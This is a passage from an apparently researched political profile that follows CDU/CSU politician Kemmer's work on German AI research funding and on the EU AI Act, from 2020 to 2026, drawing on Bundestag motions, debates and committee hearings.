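Several experts defended existing research programmes. Morik was surprised that the Union had forgotten the successes of its own minister Karliczek, above all the AI centres. Ute Schmid, a professor in Bamberg, also thought well of the programmes since 2018 and did not blame the government alone for the empty Humboldt chairs. She suspected that bureaucracy and foreign researchers' view of German universities also played a part. Jarzombek took the experts' comments as praise for the 2018 strategy and criticism of the current government. Morik had indeed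 praised Karliczek's strategy, but Schmid had praised the research ministry's programmes without distinguishing between governments. Bienert's complaints covered the past four years, including more than a year of Union-led government, and he said the failures went back much further.

### The committee's rejection

The hearing came late. The Union had requested it in October 2023 and had to invoke a rule of procedure in April 2024 to get the committee to report on its progress, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024). The SPD replied that the Union could have discussed its motion alongside the government's AI action plan the previous November.

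On 12 June 2024 the research committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. The three governing groups voted against it, as did Die Linke and the BSW, a party that had split from Die Linke. The AfD abstained. The digital committee, to which Kemmer belonged, also recommended rejection, with only the CDU/CSU voting in favour of the motion.

The governing groups mostly argued that the motion was unnecessary. The FDP found nothing new in it, and the SPD said the government was already expanding AI computing centres and funding skilled staff. The SPD also asked how the Union would pay for its plans, which was a reasonable question because the motion gave no total cost. Mann had asked in the plenary what would be left for business to do if the state supplied the computers, the staff and the first orders.

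Sitte objected that an anchor customer would leave the risk with the public. The BSW and Omid Nouripour of the Greens criticized the motion for not addressing how AI would affect jobs, and the BSW said it also left out military AI. These are real gaps, but a motion on research funding does not have to cover everything.

### In government again, 2025–2026

The CDU/CSU returned to government with the SPD in May 2025, and Kemmer, as deputy chair of the parliamentary group, was now responsible for both research and digital affairs. The coalition agreement promised an "AI gigafactory" programme of 100,000 graphics processors, about 27 times as many as in the Jülich cluster of 2023 and far more than the Union had specified in opposition. The agreement also made all its measures subject to available funds, the same reservation that had weakened the motion. Because it is a joint text of three parties,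 it cannot be taken as Kemmer's personal position.

In July 2025 the cabinet adopted a "high-tech agenda" that names AI as a key technology and aims for a tenth of economic output to be based on AI by 2030. There is no agreed way to measure this share, so the government may find it easy to declare the target met.

Some of what the Union demanded in 2023 has happened, but the new coalition can take little credit. JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer (capable of at least a billion billion calculations per second), opened in Jülich in September 2025, as the centre there had already planned when the Union wrote its motion. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, chose Stuttgart in December 2024 and Jülich in March 2025 as sites for "AI factories", which help start-ups and smaller firms use such computers. This comes close to the motion's demand for separate access, but both decisions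 preceded the change of government. They also relied on shared European money, which Kemmer had recommended in 2021 but her group did not call for in its motion.

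## Kemmer on the EU AI Act, 2020–2026

The European Commission opened the debate on an AI law with its White Paper of 19 February 2020. It proposed an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning research and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning rules. It also divided uses of AI into high and low risk.

The CDU/CSU and the SPD, then governing together, replied with motion 19/22181, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), which they tabled for the Bundestag's AI debate on 11 September that year. The leaders of both groups signed it, and it does not mention Kemmer, so it shows only what her group had agreed with the SPD.

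The two groups supported European rules but wanted a third ecosystem, one of "agility", with room to experiment and grow quickly. They argued that the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so regulators should consider the particular use and both the likelihood and severity of harm. They asked for a review of whether two risk classes were enough. Two months later, Nadine Schön, speaking only for the Union, warned against very fine risk classes.

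Their toughest proposal was that operators of high-risk systems should be liable for any damage the AI causes, much as German law holds the keeper of a car or an animal liable without fault. But they were sceptical of a central European supervisory body and thought that AI should in principle face no higher hurdles than other technologies. They also praised the GDPR as an example of Europe setting standards for the world, though by 2023 the Union was citing it as a warning.

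### How the AI Act works

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it in 2024. At a hearing of the digital committee that May, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), Kilian Groß of the European Commission described it as a product law for all sectors that should never go further than the risk requires. The Act has four levels:

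| Risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | a system that harms people by exploiting their age or disability | ban |
| High | credit scoring | risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
| Limited | a chatbot | users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | a spam filter | no special duties |

General-purpose models do not fit this scale, because one model can both write poems and assess loan applications. The Act therefore has separate rules for their developers. Under the original timetable, the bans applied six months after the Act came into force, the rules for these models after one year, and most other provisions after two. Makers of products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, had three years.

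### The Union's demands of July 2023

The CDU/CSU group tabled motion 20/7583 (Bundestag, *Europäische KI-Verordnung*, 2023) on 4 July 2023, as the European Parliament, Council and Commission were beginning to negotiate the final text of the AI Act. The Council had largely left generative AI out of its position in December 2022. After the success of ChatGPT, the Parliament added rules for foundation models. The CDU/CSU group had mixed views of the Parliament's text but welcomed its move towards different rules for different sectors.

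Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt signed the motion for the group. Kemmer opened the plenary debate on it and was the group's rapporteur in committee, so she is much more closely connected with it than with the group's motion on research funding.

The group wanted the definition of AI to centre on machine learning. Both drafts also covered logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which a computer reasons with rules written by programmers. The group feared that conventional software already in use would suddenly have to meet new requirements. This worry was reasonable, but a person wrongly refused a loan is harmed just as much if the program followed handwritten rules. The adopted Act still covers logic-based systems that draw inferences, but excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

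**Overlap with other laws.** The group listed nine areas where the Act's relationship to existing or planned EU law needed clarifying, from the GDPR to platform work. A manufacturer of medical devices, for example, should not have to prove the same thing under two laws. But the group also used overlap as an argument for removing protections. It wanted to delete the copyright duties for foundation models on the grounds that they belonged in the copyright directive, yet it proposed no change to that directive. It also wanted a special rule to make it easier to develop AI with personal data, which goes well beyond avoiding duplication.

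The group wanted all member states to interpret and enforce the Act in the same way, so that German firms would not face stricter authorities at home, as it believed they sometimes did under the GDPR. But it also opposed large new authorities in Brussels. These aims are hard to combine. The GDPR already relies on national authorities that coordinate through a European board, and that arrangement had disappointed the group.

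Only very large developers of foundation models should have to meet the Parliament's documentation duties. Lawmakers would list these developers by clear criteria, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large platforms. Other developers would follow only the rules for systems that are not high-risk.

The exemption would have let a start-up release a model without the technical file that the Parliament wanted from every developer. But if a software firm built a credit-scoring system on that model, the system would be high-risk, and the firm would need information about the model to meet its own duties. The Union wanted buyers to be able to meet these duties, yet its exemption would have left the start-up's customers to obtain the information by contract. Some might have preferred a large laboratory's model because the documentation was included.

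A large laboratory would still have had to meet the documentation duties. The Union was therefore stricter on this point than the government, which at the time wanted only self-regulation for foundation models.

The adopted Act is stricter than the Union's proposal for both. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

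By a rough calculation, a small developer's model would fall far below that threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each text fragment, so a model with seven billion parameters, the size of the one from OpenGPT-X, trained on four trillion fragments would need about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, a sixtieth of the threshold. The Act has two tiers, as the Union wanted, but the lower tier also requires documentation. The upper tier depends on the model rather than the size of the company, which makes more sense if the worry is what a model can do, because a small company can build a very capable one.

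The group's other demands had mixed success:

| Demand in the motion | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| remove the environment as a criterion for high risk | the test refers to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| remove targeted job advertising from the high-risk list | still on the list |
| cover only decisions on admission in education | also covers grading and monitoring of exams |
| delete the separate fundamental rights assessment | kept, mainly for public services, credit scoring and some insurance |
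| widen the exemption for research | exempts systems developed solely for scientific research |

The motion was one of many attempts to influence the negotiations, so these matches do not show that the Union caused the changes.

### The debate of 13 October 2023

Kemmer stated her own position on the Act most clearly in a 2023 Bundestag speech (*Stenografischer Bericht, 129. Sitzung*). She began with everyday uses of AI, such as unlocking a phone with one's face and starting a robot vacuum cleaner remotely, and said AI could help with the shortage of skilled workers, health care and climate change. She said that about three quarters of large language models came from the United States and another 15 per cent from China. She warned that stifling new technologies "out of pure ideology" would be a serious political mistake.

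Kemmer did not reject the Act, but she wanted rules that companies could follow in practice, especially start-ups and smaller firms, which have no large legal departments. She thought the government should be alarmed that well-known AI companies had said they would leave if the Act went too far. She accused the coalition of missing deadlines and being largely absent from the negotiations. She also said that contradictions between the Act and the GDPR had to be removed and that Germany needed a "paradigm shift" towards more practical data protection.

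Her best argument is about small firms, since the fixed costs of compliance are a heavier burden for a company with ten employees than for Google. Her opening examples, a vacuum cleaner and a phone that checks its owner's face, are less helpful because the adopted Act barely affects them. Her speech did not discuss the difficult cases, which were systems that make decisions about people.

Tabea Rößner of the Greens did. She cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which, she said, AI had led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families, and objected to the Union's plan to delete the fundamental rights assessment. She also disputed that rules hold back business, arguing that common standards give companies legal certainty and a level playing field, and that many companies were asking for them. She therefore called demands for deregulation "anachronistic". Kemmer interjected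 that the Union wanted "the right regulation". They disagreed mainly about whether this particular text would give companies certainty, since a binding law can still leave a firm unsure whether its product is high-risk.

Petra Sitte of Die Linke thought the draft too weak. She complained that large technology companies could judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk, while schools, authorities and charities that used their models would carry more of the burden. Kemmer called this nonsense ("So ein Quatsch!") but gave no reason. Sitte had a point about self-assessment, because the adopted Act lets a provider conclude that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, though it must document its reasons and register the system. On foundation models, however, the Union's proposal would have kept duties on the companies Sitte was worried about.

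The FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser said generative AI had caught the Union unprepared and that the AI strategies it had helped to write did not even mention the technology, according to the Bundestag's summary. His criticism of the strategies is fair, but the Council had also largely left generative AI out of its position in December 2022, when the FDP was in government and the Union was not.

Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked why the Union had not carried out its ideas on AI and digitisation when it could. Kemmer replied from her seat that the Act was only now being negotiated. That is a good answer on the Act, since the Union had less than eight months in government after it was proposed in April 2021, but it does not answer the wider question about digitisation, which included why Germany had no digital ministry.

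Armand Zorn of the SPD pointed out that the Union's own members of the European Parliament had voted for the compromise that the motion now opposed. He overstated his case when he added that the motion contained nothing on how to handle generative AI, since it made detailed demands on foundation models. His SPD colleague Parsa Marvi criticised the wider research exemption, noting that OpenAI had started as a non-profit research organisation and now dominated the market.

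Michael Theurer, a state secretary in the digital ministry, was more welcoming and said some of the Union's points guided the government's negotiating position. Schön immediately asked how that fitted with the criticism from the coalition's other speakers.

Kemmer said in her speech that Germany was always talking about the risks of AI and "terrible scenarios", and that it needed more courage and curiosity instead. When Theurer mentioned Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could mean the end of humanity, and said one need not go that far, Kemmer called out that even the FDP was "only negative". She did not discuss severe risks or loss of control over AI in the speech.

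### In the digital committee

The committee discussed the motion on 15 November 2023 together with the AI Safety Summit, which Britain had hosted two weeks earlier. The summit dealt mainly with grave risks from the most capable systems. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Kemmer asked no questions. Reinhard Brandl presented the motion and said that asking how Europe could produce more models was more useful than asking how to regulate the few it had. Catarina dos Santos-Wintz, also of the CDU/CSU, asked whether the government had wanted more from the summit, and about China's part in it.

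The committee recommended rejecting the motion. The CDU/CSU voted for the motion, the three governing groups and Die Linke voted against it, and the AfD abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023). The three other committees that considered it voted the same way. The Greens criticised the motion for seeking uniform enforcement while opposing a European authority. The FDP agreed with much of it but found civil rights missing, especially limits on facial recognition. Die Linke said it made no sense to take systems for placing job advertisements off the high-risk list, because they had already shown a risk of discrimination.

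Kemmer was much more active at the hearing of 15 May 2024 on how Germany should apply the finished Act. She began by remarking that everyone was calling for less bureaucracy, yet the committee was discussing a supervisory structure that made even specialists dizzy. She then asked Robert Kilian, the head of the testing company CertifAI, whether existing accreditations could play a part in conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. Kilian, whose company stood to gain from the market for such tests, advised building on those accreditations so that companies would keep the contacts they already had.

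She also asked about the advantages of making the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the supervisory authority. Kilian said that a single federal authority would avoid the uneven supervision seen in data protection, where founders had told him that dealing with the authorities was more demanding in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich. The Union had raised the same concern in its motion. A single federal authority would prevent uneven supervision within Germany, but not between member states.

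Kemmer asked two experts where the staff would come from. Kilian recommended hiring at once and making it easier to move between business, research and supervision. Patrick Glauner, a professor in Deggendorf, wanted most specialists to work on new products and research rather than in supervisory bodies, and said the state would have to pay more to attract them. Kemmer linked both questions to her complaint that the government had not updated the national AI strategy.

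Kemmer also asked about regulatory sandboxes. The project group she chaired in the AI commission had promoted them, but she now called them perhaps only a "second-best solution", because companies should be able to innovate in the real world too. Glauner confirmed that a sandbox does not lower the Act's requirements, although the authority can refrain from imposing fines. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the start-up association was more hopeful and suggested admitting whole companies, so that a start-up would not need new approval each time it changed its idea. This would partly address Kemmer's objection, since young firms often change their product several times.

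Kemmer also took up Glauner's idea of a competition, run by SPRIND, to find the best testing bodies. In the Bundestag's record, all her questions are about making the system workable for companies and authorities. Other members asked about consumer complaints, workers' participation and facial recognition in public places.

### Delay and implementation, 2025–2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The package would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until technical standards were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It would also change the GDPR to make clear that developers can rely on a "legitimate interest" when they train AI with personal data. This change is close to the special rule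 the CDU/CSU had wanted in 2023.

Kemmer's role as deputy chair of the CDU/CSU group does not by itself show whether she favoured the delay. The Union's earlier demand for workable rules could support either a postponement or a quick decision to give firms certainty.

The AI Act applies directly in Germany, but the Bundestag still had to decide who would supervise it. The government's bill of February 2026 gave the Bundesnetzagentur the central role, as Kilian had suggested in answer to Kemmer. Kemmer was not on the list of speakers when the Bundestag debated the bill on 20 March, and she left for the state government before the Bundestag voted on it on 11 June.
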